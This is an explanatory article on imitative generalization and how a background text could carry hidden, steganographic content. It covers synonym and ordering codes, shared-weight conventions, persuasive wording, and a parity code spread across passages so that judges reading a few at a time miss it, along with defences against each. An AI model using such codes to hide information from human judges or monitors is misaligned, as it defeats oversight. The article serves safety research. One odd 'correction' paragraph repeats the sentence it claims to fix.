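# Hidden content in human-readable background text learned for AI prediction

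## Learning a prior as readable text

Imitative generalization, also known as learning the prior, is a proposed method for getting trustworthy answers from machine learning when people cannot check those answers. A computer searches for a background text that people find plausible and that helps them predict existing data. People then use the text to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in *Learning the prior* (July 2020). Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, published a simplified version in January 2021 under the name imitative generalization.

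The method depends on people understanding the text. Hidden content is information in a text that changes what a model predicts but that no human reader notices. A text that reads as ordinary prose may carry it in its word choice, word order or length. People who approve such a text have approved only part of what the model will use.

### The problem with a network's own prior

Supervised learning starts from labelled training data D, which consists of pairs (x, y) of a question and its answer. The goal is usually to answer the questions in a target dataset D*, which have no labels and may come from different circumstances. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasts from the last few years, and D* contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The standard approach is to fit a neural network to D and then run it on D*.

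Many rules can fit D equally well and still disagree about D*. Technical details of training determine which rule a network learns. It may be the rule with the smallest weights, the one the training algorithm reaches most easily, or the one that holds up best when units are randomly switched off during training. These tendencies amount to a prior, since they favor some rules over others before any data arrive. Christiano objects that none of them leads to anything close to what a thoughtful person would believe after studying D. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they may extend what they have learned in ways that people would reject. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, quotes Christiano's diagnosis that networks use the "wrong universal prior".

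(Correction to the sentence above, which repeats the title by mistake. It should read: *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, quotes Christiano's diagnosis that networks use the "wrong universal prior".)

Barnes illustrated the problem with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in D stands on snow, while some huskies in D* stand on grass. One rule that labels D perfectly is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. Another is that a picture shows a husky if its lower half contains many white pixels. Nothing in ordinary training favours the rule about the dog, but a person would favour it at once, even one who had never learned to tell breeds apart.

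Barnes was more broadly concerned with how to supervise models that have more information than their overseers. Developers can train a model to answer questions truthfully only where people can recognise a good answer. A model would do just as well in that training if it always gave the answer a person would give, even where it had the information for a better one. Its overseers would then lack the knowledge to judge its plans.

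### The objective

If D is small, a person can read all of it and answer the questions in D* directly. If D is small but D* is large, people can answer a random sample of D*, and a model can learn to imitate them and answer the rest. Neural networks are reliable here because the remaining questions are of the same kind as those in the training sample. This approach becomes difficult when D contains billions of examples, because a person has time to read only a few pages.

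Christiano proposed to put the lessons of D into those few pages. The search looks for the background text z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y | x, z), with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in D.

The text z might contain methods for extrapolating trends, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. Prior(z), the human prior score, is the probability that a person gives to the text before seeing the data. The function f is a model that predicts how probable a person would find the answer y to a question x if they took z as true. The sum is therefore high when people who relied on the text would give high probability to the answers in D.

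This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. If the answers are independent given z, the probability of the data is a product with one factor per example, and the logarithm turns it into a sum. The best z is the text that a person would find most probable after taking all of D into account. Nobody has to read all of D, because people judge the text by itself and one example at a time.

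The objective includes the prior score only once, while the sum grows with the number of examples. When D is large, a small improvement on each example can therefore outweigh a considerable loss of plausibility. Evidence should work this way, provided the improvement comes from what readers learn from the text.

A text can also express uncertainty, as in Christiano's example of a statement that R0, the average number of people one infected person infects, is somewhere between 2 and 3. For such texts, the prior term becomes a penalty for distance from the person's initial beliefs. Christiano measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

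Charlie Steiner, commenting on the proposal, asked what would stop f from storing facts about D. Christiano replied that f is trained to match people's judgements, not D, so storing those facts would not increase its reward. Facts about D can improve the score only through z, so only the text is optimised to record what can be learned from D.

### Barnes's procedure

Barnes turned the objective into a sequence of steps.

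1. People read candidate texts and judge how plausible each one is. Since few people can state a probability for a long text, they compare two texts and say which is likelier. A model learns to imitate these judgements.
2. People read a candidate text with a question from D and judge how plausible an answer is, assuming that the text is true. A second model, the stand-in reader, learns to imitate them.
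3. A search uses both models to score texts and keeps the one with the highest total, z*. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge those as well and the two models train on the new judgements.
4. People receive z* and use it to answer a sample of the questions in D*.
5. A final model learns to imitate these answers and then answers the rest of D*.

In the dog example, z* is a set of written instructions for recognising breeds. A labeller sees a husky on grass, reads that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, and judges how likely the picture is to show a husky. The final model learns from that judgement. Barnes acknowledged that nobody needs this method for dogs, since an employer could give the labellers an existing guide. It is meant for subjects where no guide exists and where the patterns are too complicated for people to find by looking through examples.

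One reader of Christiano's post wondered whether the method only moves the problem to the final model, which also has a strange prior. Christiano answered that developers can draw as many samples from D* as they like, so the final model never has to generalize from one kind of question to another. People do that generalizing when they apply the text.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised the case of a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N new questions. If each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic, the expected number of catastrophic answers is 0.1 during training and one in use, so the model will probably pass training. Christiano agreed that the method ensures only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. On this view, the method's benefit is that it gives people some standard for judging the model's behaviour on D*.

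Christiano also named two weaknesses. Finding z may be much harder than fitting a network to D, and a person with a few pages of notes may predict less well than someone who has practised on D for years. The proposed solution to the second is to have AI help people use texts that are far too long to read.

The method has remained mostly an idea. Barnes called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) reported experiments on storing what a model learns in written instructions. A commenter saw big similarities to imitative generalization, but described that proposal as underspecified and knew of no empirical work on it.

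### Why the text has to be legible

People decide how the lessons of D extend to D* by rejecting implausible lessons when they score the text and applying the remaining ones when they answer questions from D*. Both decisions depend on how they understand the text. In the husky example, the prior score counts against a rule about white pixels only if the people scoring the text can see the rule in it.

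Here, a text is legible if what a person understands from it determines the predictions a model makes with it. Even a fluent, sensible paragraph about huskies is not legible in this sense if the model's predictions depend on some other feature of the paragraph.

The requirement also separates imitative generalization from a simpler scheme that a reader suggested to Barnes, which would train a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, and penalise explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing in the simpler scheme ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction. Imitative generalization ties them together by scoring a text by how well people predict with it.

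Christiano thought that this measure would keep the text readable, since z "has no purpose other than to help a human make predictions". But Steiner expected some "human-incomprehensible bits" to pass through z even if developers required it to resemble human writing. Christiano's argument is sound if people evaluate every text in the search. In practice the search relies on f, so the argument holds only to the extent that f imitates people accurately, including on texts that the search has selected for their high scores.

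There is some reason to doubt that imitation. Another reader asked whether an image classifier trained by the method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Christiano said it would, for the same reason existing classifiers are.

### Hidden content and steganography

Hidden content is information in a text that changes a model's predictions but is not part of what a person understands from it. If two texts mean the same thing to people and lead them to the same answers, but a model predicts the data better with one of them, the advantage comes from hidden content.

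Hidden content differs from other faults in a text that can lead to poor answers. A vague text, such as one that describes huskies as handsome dogs, gives little help to a person or to a model that reads as a person does. A text that is too short may leave out how huskies differ from similar breeds, so both readers lack that fact. A false text may state that huskies have drooping ears, but people can see the claim and doubt it or check it against photographs. When a text has hidden content, its visible claims may be true, precise and sufficient for many questions, while the model's predictions depend partly on something else.

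Steganography is the older and narrower idea. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "communicating in a way that hides the existence of the communication". In the classic illustration, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads, so the letters must look innocent. The prisoners intend to deceive the warden, but a search over background texts may keep a wording merely because it raises the score, without anyone intending to deceive.

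In the classical theory, a message is steganographic if it contains hidden information but is statistically indistinguishable from innocent messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this definition requires a known set of innocent messages for comparison. No such set exists for the written reasoning of language models, because assembling one would require already knowing which samples are innocent. The same problem applies to background texts found by a search.

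Their alternative is to measure how much a message improves two readers' performance on a task. The receiver may know the code, while the sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. They call the difference between the two improvements the steganographic gap. If a message raised the receiver's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap would be 20 points. The measure doesn't require evidence of intent or a judgement about whether the message looks odd.

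This comparison supports defining hidden content in terms of readers, but a person cannot replace the sentinel. A model may predict better than a person because it calculates faster or remembers more of a long text. If the text states a formula that a person understands but cannot work out by hand, the model's advantage does not come from hidden content. Using a sentinel of similar ability to the model is meant to exclude such cases.

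Researchers disagree about what counts as steganography. Artem Karpov, who has surveyed experiments on hidden reasoning in language models, reserves the term for writing that conceals the presence of a message. He objects to applying it to an experiment on loan applications in which a model learned to discuss English applicants in a more negative or questioning light. He calls this dog-whistling, because every word is readable but its significance depends on the reader. In an experiment by Skaf and colleagues, a model came to write "R" and "L", apparently for right and left. Karpov classes this as ciphered reasoning, because anyone can see that the letters stand for something, but Anwar and colleagues cite the experiment among early signs of steganographic capability.

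Whether a background text is called steganography matters less than whether people understood what the model used in it. Readable text that means one thing to a person and another to a model contains hidden content, whether or not it meets Karpov's standard for steganography.

### The difficulties Barnes listed

Barnes named three difficulties with using text for z. One is that the text may hold so much information that a person would need an impractically long time to work through it. Another is that the search is hard because text offers no gradient, the signal that tells a training algorithm which small change would improve the result. Barnes suggested having people propose candidate texts and training a model to imitate how they explore.

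Barnes considered the largest difficulty to be that words may convey some knowledge poorly. A written account of everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how to help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold. Barnes therefore also considered making z a neural network with written annotations, so that people could use parts of it without a full explanation in words of how they work.

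Hidden content is not one of the three, but the limits of language are relevant to it. When ordinary prose cannot express what can be learned from D, the objective still rewards any text that improves the stand-in reader's predictions, even if the text does so through features people do not notice.

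## A worked case: a dog-breed guide with a hidden signal

Imitative generalization has a built-in defence against hidden content. The search scores a background text by the predictions people make with it, and people cannot use a code they do not notice. Suppose people made every judgement themselves, with no stand-in reader, and found two versions of a dog-breed guide equally plausible. If both versions also led them to the same answer on every photo in the training data D, the versions would have the same prior score and the same sum over D. The search would not favour either version, even if one contained a code.

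In his reply to Steiner, Christiano extended this defence to f, the stand-in reader. Because f is trained to match people, decoding a signal that they miss does not reduce its training loss. He added that the same holds if f learns through amplification or debate, in which people judge hard questions with the help of AI, since people still define the loss.

The defence weakens when f supplies most of the scores, because hidden content can then raise a score wherever f differs from the people it imitates. People can't supply most of the scores themselves, since a search that tried a million texts on a thousand photos each would need a billion judgements. Hidden content can also raise a score if a text's wording influences people without their noticing.

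### How a code can raise the score

No model imitates people perfectly, so the score f gives a text is the score people would give plus some error. A search for the highest total tends to pick texts whose errors raise their scores. Suppose a million wordings all mean the same thing to people, and the errors in their total scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 bits. The largest of a million such errors is typically almost five standard deviations above the mean, so the winning wording's total would be about 24 bits too high.

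The search may also reach kinds of text that were absent from f's training data, where f's errors could be much larger. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, noted that the scheme is easiest to analyse when models can learn to imitate most human behaviour. With weaker models, how answers generalize depends on the abilities of both the people and the models.

A hidden signal can also come from shared weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Barnes expected that developers would in practice want the scheme's models to share weights, and Christiano likewise suggested sharing them between f and a model that generates the text, to save computation. The writing model and the reading model would then have the same internal associations. Suppose the shared weights associate the word "big" with snowy scenes slightly more than the word "large". A writing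 model that has learned from snowy photos of huskies may then use "big" a little more often, and the word may make the reading model rely a little more on snow. This would be a private convention, even though nobody designed it and both words are ordinary English.

Developers could also break Christiano's condition by tuning f on the true labels. They might do this to improve a reader that performs badly, or by building the reader from a network already trained on D. For the version of the scheme where z is an annotated neural network, Barnes proposed starting from such a network because it would already contain useful features of dogs. It would probably also contain a snow detector. Once true labels affect f's training, decoding a signal about D lowers f's loss, and the search and the reader can develop a code together.

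*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes how this could happen without any intention to hide something. A language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers sample many pieces of reasoning, keep those that led to good results and train the model on them. A penalty keeps the model close to its original way of writing. At first, wording choices that don't affect the meaning are random. Some happen to coincide with success, and training makes them more common.

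The same could happen with dog guides if the reader learns from true labels. If guides that contain "big" happen to score slightly better in one round, more guides will contain it in the next, and the reader will have more chances to associate the word with whatever made those guides succeed. The penalty would do little to prevent this, because it discourages strange prose and "big" is no stranger than "large".

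Wording that influences people is a different problem, because it defeats the original argument even if people make every judgement. A guide might describe the husky's "arctic" coat and "wintry" face. Someone who has just read those words may be more likely to see a husky in a snowy picture, without noticing the effect. The search would keep the words because they would improve people's answers on D. A perfect stand-in reader would not help, since it would reproduce the influence too.

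Barnes discussed persuasion of this general kind in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. They were talking about debate between AI systems, where a model might win with arguments that people wrongly find convincing. Barnes thought this was a real problem but that developers could fix much of it by asking monitors to look for anything suspicious, banning certain kinds of rhetoric, or optimising only mildly to avoid the most persuasive argument. Monitors and bans would help with a dog guide only if somebody recognised the influence. Mild optimisation doesn't require this, but it gives up some of the legitimate improvement that a longer search would find.

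### One hidden bit

A small example shows how much a code could be worth. Its figures are invented for illustration and do not come from any experiment.

Suppose D contains 1,000 dog photos, half of them of huskies, and the task is to say whether each dog is a husky. A person using the features in the guide, such as size, coat and resemblance to a wolf, can answer correctly 90% of the time. Snow on the ground is a better cue in D and gives the right answer 99% of the time. In the target data D*, half of the huskies and half of the other dogs stand on snow, so snow gives the right answer only half the time, while the accuracy from the guide's features is still 90%.

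One version of the guide calls the husky "a large, fluffy dog" and the other calls it "a big, fluffy dog". People treat the two as the same, but the stand-in reader has learned to rely on the stated features when it reads "large" and on the snow when it reads "big", so the choice of word carries one bit of information.

Log loss measures how well a reader predicts. For each photo it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. A reader that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. One that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time has an average loss of 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644 = 0.081 bits. The last row of the table shows a reader that combines the two cues by Bayes' rule, assuming their errors are independent.

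| What the reader uses | Accuracy on D | Loss per photo on D | Accuracy on D* | Loss per photo on D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated features | 90% | 0.469 bits | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| Snow | 99% | 0.081 bits | 50% | 3.33 bits |
| Both | 99% | 0.056 bits | 50% | 2.11 bits |

Changing "large" to "big" saves 0.388 bits per photo, or about 388 bits over all of D. The objective adds up these log-probabilities, so the version with "big" scores much higher. Compared with guessing, the guide raises this reader's accuracy by 49 percentage points, while it would raise that of a similar model without the convention by 40. By Anwar and colleagues' measure, the steganographic gap is therefore 9 percentage points.

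One bit of wording can reduce the loss by 388 bits because the snow rule is already in the reader's weights, so the word only has to activate it. Conveying information that the reader lacks takes far more bits for the same reduction in loss. The snow rule fails on 10 of the 1,000 photos, and a code specifying which 10 would need about 78 bits. That code would remove the remaining 81 bits of loss, barely more than the information it contains.

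On D*, the reader that relies on snow does worse than guessing. It loses 3.3 bits per photo because it is 99% confident in answers that are wrong half the time, while a reader that gave every answer a probability of 50% would lose 1 bit. Combining the cues helps only a little. Snow was the stronger cue in D, so the combined reader follows it whenever the two disagree.

These losses on D* occur only if developers let the stand-in reader answer the new questions. In Barnes's full procedure, people label the sample of D*. They read "big", think of a big dog and get 90% of the answers right. The final model learns from those answers, though it might keep some of the snow rule if it shares weights with the stand-in reader and there are too few human answers to train it out.

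Even when people answer the questions, the code can do harm by making the search choose a worse guide. Suppose another guide has no code but describes huskies so well that people who use it are right 95% of the time. Its loss on D is 0.286 bits per photo, so the coded guide still beats it by about 206 bits. People then receive the coded guide, see nothing wrong with it, and answer 90% of D* correctly instead of 95%.

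### The capacity of ordinary prose

A guide could carry far more than a single bit. If 100 places in the text allow a choice between two equivalent words, there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the guide, so the choices can carry 100 bits. Twenty breeds can appear in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the order of the entries can carry about 61 more. Together, word choice and order can carry about 161 bits without changing any claim about dogs.

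This count is probably low, since it leaves out sentence structure, punctuation, length and level of detail. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) reports that language models can hide a whole text inside a different text of the same length. On that basis, a 1,000-word guide might hold another 1,000 words, or thousands of bits. A dog guide would hold less than a text that could be about anything, because it also has to describe the dogs correctly.

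The prior score does not penalize such a code. People judge how likely a guide is to be true, and they would give the same judgment whether it says "large" or "big". If they compared the two versions, as in Barnes's procedure, they would call it a tie. All 2¹⁶¹ versions therefore have the same prior score, and the choice among them depends only on the reader's predictions on D.

A stricter use of probability, dividing the guide's prior probability equally among all its versions, would not change the result. Each version would receive a share of 1 in 2¹⁶¹, and so a penalty of 161 bits, whether or not it contained a code, so their ranking would stay the same.

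People could judge the guide less likely if it stated the snow rule openly, but in this example that might not be enough. An advantage of 388 bits is a factor of about 10¹¹⁷. The open rule would lose only if people judged it less likely than the ordinary guide by more than that factor, and nobody makes judgements that extreme. Barnes's own version of the husky example avoids this problem because both rules fit D perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the prior.

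An open snow rule could therefore survive the search, but it would do less harm than a hidden one because the people who label D* would see it. They could reason that it described how the dogs in D were photographed, and ignore it when they saw a husky on grass. With the hidden signal, people cannot reject the rule at either stage.

### What a limit on capacity guarantees

A code of limited size can fit only a limited number of accidents in the data. A standard result in learning theory, often called the Occam bound, makes this precise. It starts with one fixed text and one fixed reader. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the reader's accuracy on n randomly drawn photos exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If the search can choose among 2ᵏ texts, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most 2ᵏ times as large. Setting this chance equal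 to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For 161 bits, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the result is 0.076. Whichever version the search chooses, its accuracy on D is at most about 7.6 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new photos from the same source. A reader that got 99% of D right would get at least 91.4% of such photos right. The limit is 24 points with only the 1,000 photos in the example, and below 1 point with a million.

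Developers must fix the reader before anyone looks at D. If they tune the reader on the true labels, they are choosing among readers as well as texts, and 161 bits no longer describes the number of possibilities. The calculation also covers only different wordings of one guide. If the search also varies the guide's claims, those choices add to k.

Even when these conditions hold, the bound compares photos in D only with new photos drawn in the same way, so it does not apply to D*. Huskies would still stand on snow in those new photos. A reader that used the snow rule would get about 99% of them right, well within the bound, but would get half of D* wrong. Limits on capacity protect against codes that memorise individual photos, but not against a bit that switches on a rule true only in D.

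### The objection in the literature

Nobody appears to have raised this objection explicitly in the early discussions of imitative generalization. Steiner's comment on *Learning the prior* came closest. It described a text containing patterns that would train f on background knowledge and would not look much like human writing. Steiner expected that requiring the text to resemble human writing would at least keep the number of incomprehensible bits "sharply limited". Such a limit would not help in the husky example, because one bit is enough. Steiner and Christiano did not discuss a text in which every word is ordinary.

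Barnes discussed two related cases. In the version where z is an annotated neural network, someone could label a snow detector as a husky detector without losing any accuracy on D. Barnes hoped that people would catch the mistake, since they could see that ears, tail and coat contributed nothing to the result. In the interview with Filan, Barnes mentioned a text that instructs people to copy the output of a large neural network. Such a text would do very well on D, but people would have no idea whether to trust it on new questions. In both cases, anyone who looks for the suspicious element can see it, so Barnes could rely on human judgement to reject it.

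Later critics focused on other weaknesses. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered whether imitative generalization could help people find out what a model has learned about the world. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. In their counterexample, the model of the world that predicts best has no concepts for familiar things such as "diamond" and "robber". People who adopted it could predict what a camera would show but could not say whether the diamond was safe. They would at least know this, unlike people who believe they have understood a coded guide. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also criticizes the scheme, but its main technical concern is how people could judge whether a text is plausible when it is too large for them to read.

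In its 2022 *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center explicitly raised steganography as an objection to a related proposal. Several contestants wanted to train a reporter, a model that answers questions about what another model has learned, by rewarding it when its answers helped an auxiliary model perform some task. The Center said the reporter could pass large amounts of information to the auxiliary model by varying the phrasing and syntax of its answers without changing their meaning. It considered such channels "essentially always available" and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed for this reason.

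The objection concerns answers, but a guide relates to a stand-in reader much as the reporter relates to the auxiliary model. The important difference is that developers train the auxiliary model to do its task well, so decoding a hidden signal directly improves its performance, whereas they train the stand-in reader to match people. The Center's argument therefore applies fully to a reader that developers have tuned on true labels. With a reader trained as Christiano intended, a code depends partly on imitation errors, shared weights or the influence of wording on people.

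### Remedies inside the scheme

Barnes's procedure already includes one remedy, retraining the models on people's judgements of each new kind of text. In the example, people would answer questions using the "big" version and follow the features it states. If the errors of those features and of the snow are independent, the two point to different answers in 10.8% of the photos in D, so about 108 of every thousand new judgements would contradict the snow rule. Training on these judgements should weaken the convention. The search might then find another wording that exploits another error, so retraining has to continue for as long as the search does, and each round requires more work from people.

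Photos from D* would make this training much more effective. The stated features and the snow disagree in half of them, and developers don't need the true labels because f only has to match people's answers. Christiano's original version trains f on questions from both datasets. Barnes separates the reader for D from the model for D*, so each model works on the kind of question it was trained on, but the reader that guides the search is never given the photos that would best reveal its reliance on snow. In a later comment, Christiano accepted either arrangement and ruled out only training a model on D and then running it on D*.

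Developers can also check the reader directly by giving people the chosen guide and comparing their answers with the reader's, but the overall rate of agreement can mislead. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, disagree on 18% of the photos in D. The reader that follows snow disagrees with a person on only 10.8%, so by this measure it would seem to match a person better than a second person does.

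Accuracy is more revealing. On 100 photos from D, people would make about 10 mistakes and the coded reader about 1. A faithful stand-in reader should reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes, so a score far above theirs is a warning. A reader with a true error rate of 10% would make at most one mistake in 100 photos only about 1 time in 3,100. This test is easy to run and does not require anyone to find the code. It fails when the wording has influenced people too, because their accuracy on D then rises together with the reader's. To detect that, developers would have to give different people differently worded guides and see whether their answers differed.

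Giving the writer and reader separate weights removes the associations they would otherwise share, but a search can still discover a reader's peculiarities by trial and error, since every score contains some information about them. Using several separate readers would make this harder. If four readers had independent errors and the search used their average score, the standard deviation of the error would fall by half, and the undeserved advantage of the best of a million wordings would fall from about 24 bits to 12. Errors common to all four would remain, and readers that learned from the same human judgements, or started from the same language model, could well share many errors.

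Another approach is to give the search fewer choices. Alphabetical order removes the 61 bits in the arrangement of the entries, and a fixed vocabulary removes the 100 bits in the synonyms. Contestants for the Center's prizes similarly proposed stripping out information unrelated to the meaning of an answer, asking questions with few possible answers, and requiring answers to be consistent with one another.

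The Alignment Research Center thought that such measures could make a code much harder to compute, but noted that a model could get around them by putting its message into claims people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can exclude questions plainly unrelated to the task, but less obvious ones are harder to rule out. A dog guide could give the typical weight of a husky as 21 or 22 kilograms. Few people would object to either figure, and no rule about order or vocabulary would affect the choice. Since a single bit is enough to switch on the snow rule, removing 160 of the 161 bits would not guarantee safety. It would, however, leave the search far fewer versions to try, and so less chance of finding one that triggers an error in the reader.

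Each time the reader scores a guide, a separate program could keep the guide's claims and choose at random among equivalent wordings. No particular wording could then gain an advantage, so the search would select only claims. In the example, the guide would contain "big" half the time, and its average loss on D would be 0.275 bits per photo whichever version the search had proposed.

That average is still better than the 0.469 that the guide's stated features give alone, so the search might keep the sentence about the husky's size merely because it sometimes brings in the word "big". A more elaborate signal would lose nearly all its value. If the reader used snow only when ten particular choices occurred together, a random wording would trigger the rule once in 1,024 times, and the average saving over D would fall from 388 bits to about 0.4.

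Choosing wording at random requires someone to decide which wordings are equivalent, and this is not always clear. *Notes on Learning the Prior* repeats an example by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which a sentence about huskies changes in small steps. The husky is first a large dog that looks quite like a wolf, then a large dog that is very similar to one, then a big dog that is very similar to one, and finally a big dog that is closely related to wolves. Each step seems harmless, but together they turn a claim about appearance into one about ancestry, which is less useful to someone looking at a photo. A program that treated all four sentences as equivalent would sometimes make the guide worse, but one that accepted only the change from "large" to "big" would leave the other wording choices to the search.

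## A background library too large for one person to read

A few pages of notes can hold only a little of what a neural network learns from billions of examples. If a person working from the notes predicts worse than the network, developers have a reason to use the network instead. Christiano therefore wanted the scheme to answer questions like those in D at least as well as a network trained directly on D. To do this, z has to hold roughly everything the network learned.

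Much of that knowledge consists of habits that have worked before. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Barnes described two debaters who disagree about a physics problem. One wants to reason from conservation of energy and the other from forces, and each can say only that their approach has worked better on past problems. Someone would have to go back through those problems to settle each such dispute. Imitative generalization would instead go through the data once and record in z when each approach works.

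Christiano at first imagined that z might be a library of books, or even a text trillions of words long. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to finish a trillion words.

### Reading with the help of models

In Christiano's version, a model called M_z produces any part of the library on request, so nobody has to write it all out. For example, given the input i, M_z might return the i-th word. Christiano doubted that one long string of words would work and preferred a tree, in which each complex idea leads to slightly simpler ones until a person can read the result. M_z then has to unpack only one step at a time.

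People consult the library through amplification or debate. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for copies of a model to answer, and the model learns to imitate the combined result. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them by examining the points in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The debaters narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library is in use, and the judge can check that without reading the program.

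The debaters argue about what to predict for x if everything in the background library z is true, and they quote short passages as evidence. A separate debate can set the prior score. Barnes imagined a debater pointing to an unreasonable passage to argue for a lower score.

The search adjusts a compact set of numbers rather than editing the library word by word. M_z generates the text from these numbers, and the stand-in reader f works from the same numbers. As a result, f could respond to a feature of the numbers that M_z never expresses in the text.

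### Legible passages in an illegible library

With a short dog guide, the stand-in reader only saves labour, because people could read two versions in full and compare the answers they gave with each. Nobody can do this with a library, so every judgement about the whole library depends on models. In a footnote to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes wrote that people would need an aligned model with enough time to read z, the background text, and show them the relevant parts, which means that a method for getting trustworthy answers would depend on a model that was already trustworthy.

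Even the choice of passages can carry information. Suppose a library contains one accurate passage about how much huskies resemble wolves and another about how easily people confuse huskies with malamutes. A model that relied on snow could show people the first passage with snowy photos and the second with photos taken on grass. People would read only true, ordinary prose, but their answers would depend on whether the photo showed snow. An opposing debater could quote the missing passage if it detected the pattern.

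Even if each passage in such a library is legible on its own, the library as a whole may not be, because a model that reads all the passages can also use relations between them.

### Scoring the whole from small groups of statements

The objective requires a prior score for z as a whole. In *Learning the smooth prior* (written in 2021 and published by Evan Hubinger in 2022), Irving thought that people could plausibly judge single statements, but he saw no good way to combine those judgements into one score.

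The probability that every statement in the library is true is hard to judge because it depends on how the statements are related. If 1,000 unrelated statements each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.00004. But 1,000 restatements of one claim are together about as probable as the claim itself.

Irving's four descriptions of a husky illustrate this, with each a small step from the last. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are nearly certain to be true or false together. Multiplying the four probabilities would give 0.66. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8.

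A generative model could produce statements on topics that range gradually from huskies to tomatoes. There would then be no clear boundary between statements that depend on each other and those that don't, so people could not sort the library into independent groups and multiply.

Mistakes about which claims depend on each other could easily decide the outcome of the search. A claim with a probability of 0.9 lowers the prior score by 0.15 bits. If people mistook 10,000 restatements of it for independent claims, they would deduct about 1,520 bits, almost four times what the snow signal gained in the dog-guide example. Irving warned that a debater could exploit this by choosing statements that only seem independent.

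Irving hoped that people could work out the probability of z from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some manageable n. He called this the n-way assumption, but did not know how to do the calculation.

Rohin Shah, who discussed the problem with Irving, thought ordinary debate might be enough. Suppose one debater says that a text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other says 10⁻²⁴, because they put the second half at 10⁻¹¹. They keep dividing the part they disagree about until they reach one sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". Irving objected that a judge who then considers only one or two statements is relying on the 2-way assumption. Shah answered that the debaters could still argue about how the rest of the text affects the sentence. Neither could say what that debate would look like, and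 Irving took this as some evidence that no workable form exists.

Becker-Kahn's notes on the scheme use a four-sided die to show that looking only at pairs of events can be misleading. A slightly stronger version of the example starts with three events: the die shows 1 or 2, it shows 1 or 3, and it shows 2 or 3. Each event has a probability of 1/2 and each pair has a probability of 1/4, but the three can never all happen together. If the third event is instead "1 or 4", every event and every pair keeps its probability, but all three happen together whenever the die shows 1. Someone who knew only these probabilities could not tell whether the combination of all three was impossible or had a probability of 1/4.

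The same thing can happen with ordinary claims. Irving borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen that amounts to four statements: economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic (it responds strongly to price), higher minimum wages make sense only if supply is inelastic, stimulus makes sense, and higher minimum wages make sense. The four together are inconsistent, but any three are consistent, so a judge who saw three at a time would never find a contradiction.

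Hubinger suggested letting a debater cite what the opposing model would have said in a different debate, which would expose the contradiction about supply. Hubinger noted that market making, a related proposal that also lets a model cite answers to other questions, cannot correct an inconsistency that is too spread out for anyone to show to a person. Citing other debates would seem to have the same limit.

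### A message that no pair of passages reveals

The die example also shows how to hide a message. Suppose three passages in a dog library each contain a choice between two equivalent words. The passage on huskies says "large" or "big", the one on coats says "often" or "frequently", and the one on sledding says "start" or "begin". The writing and reading models share a private convention that the message is the parity of these choices. The reading model uses snow as a cue if "big", "frequently" and "begin" appear an odd number of times in total in these three places, and ignores it if the number is even.

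| Husky passage | Coat passage | Sledding passage, for "ignore snow" | Sledding passage, for "use snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | often | start | begin |
| large | frequently | begin | start |
| big | often | begin | start |
| big | frequently | start | begin |

The writer picks one of the four rows at random and takes the third word from the column for the intended message. The pair "large" and "often" is then equally common under both messages, as is any other pair of words from different passages. A judge who knew the code and began by giving each message a probability of 50% would still be at 50% after reading any two passages, but could identify the message with certainty after reading all three.

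If judges see n passages at a time, the writer can spread the message over n + 1. If a thousand judges each read a different set of n passages, none of them would learn anything about the message alone. They could find it by pooling their notes, but only if they examined the right combination of passages. A library of 1,000 passages contains about 166 million groups of three and about 2 × 10²⁵ groups of eleven.

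Parity is an extreme case that a search may seldom find. Training improves a model through small gains, but a reader gains nothing from using only some of the choices in a parity code. The code is also fragile, since changing any one of the words reverses the message. Developers could reword a single passage, run the reader again, and see its predictions change.

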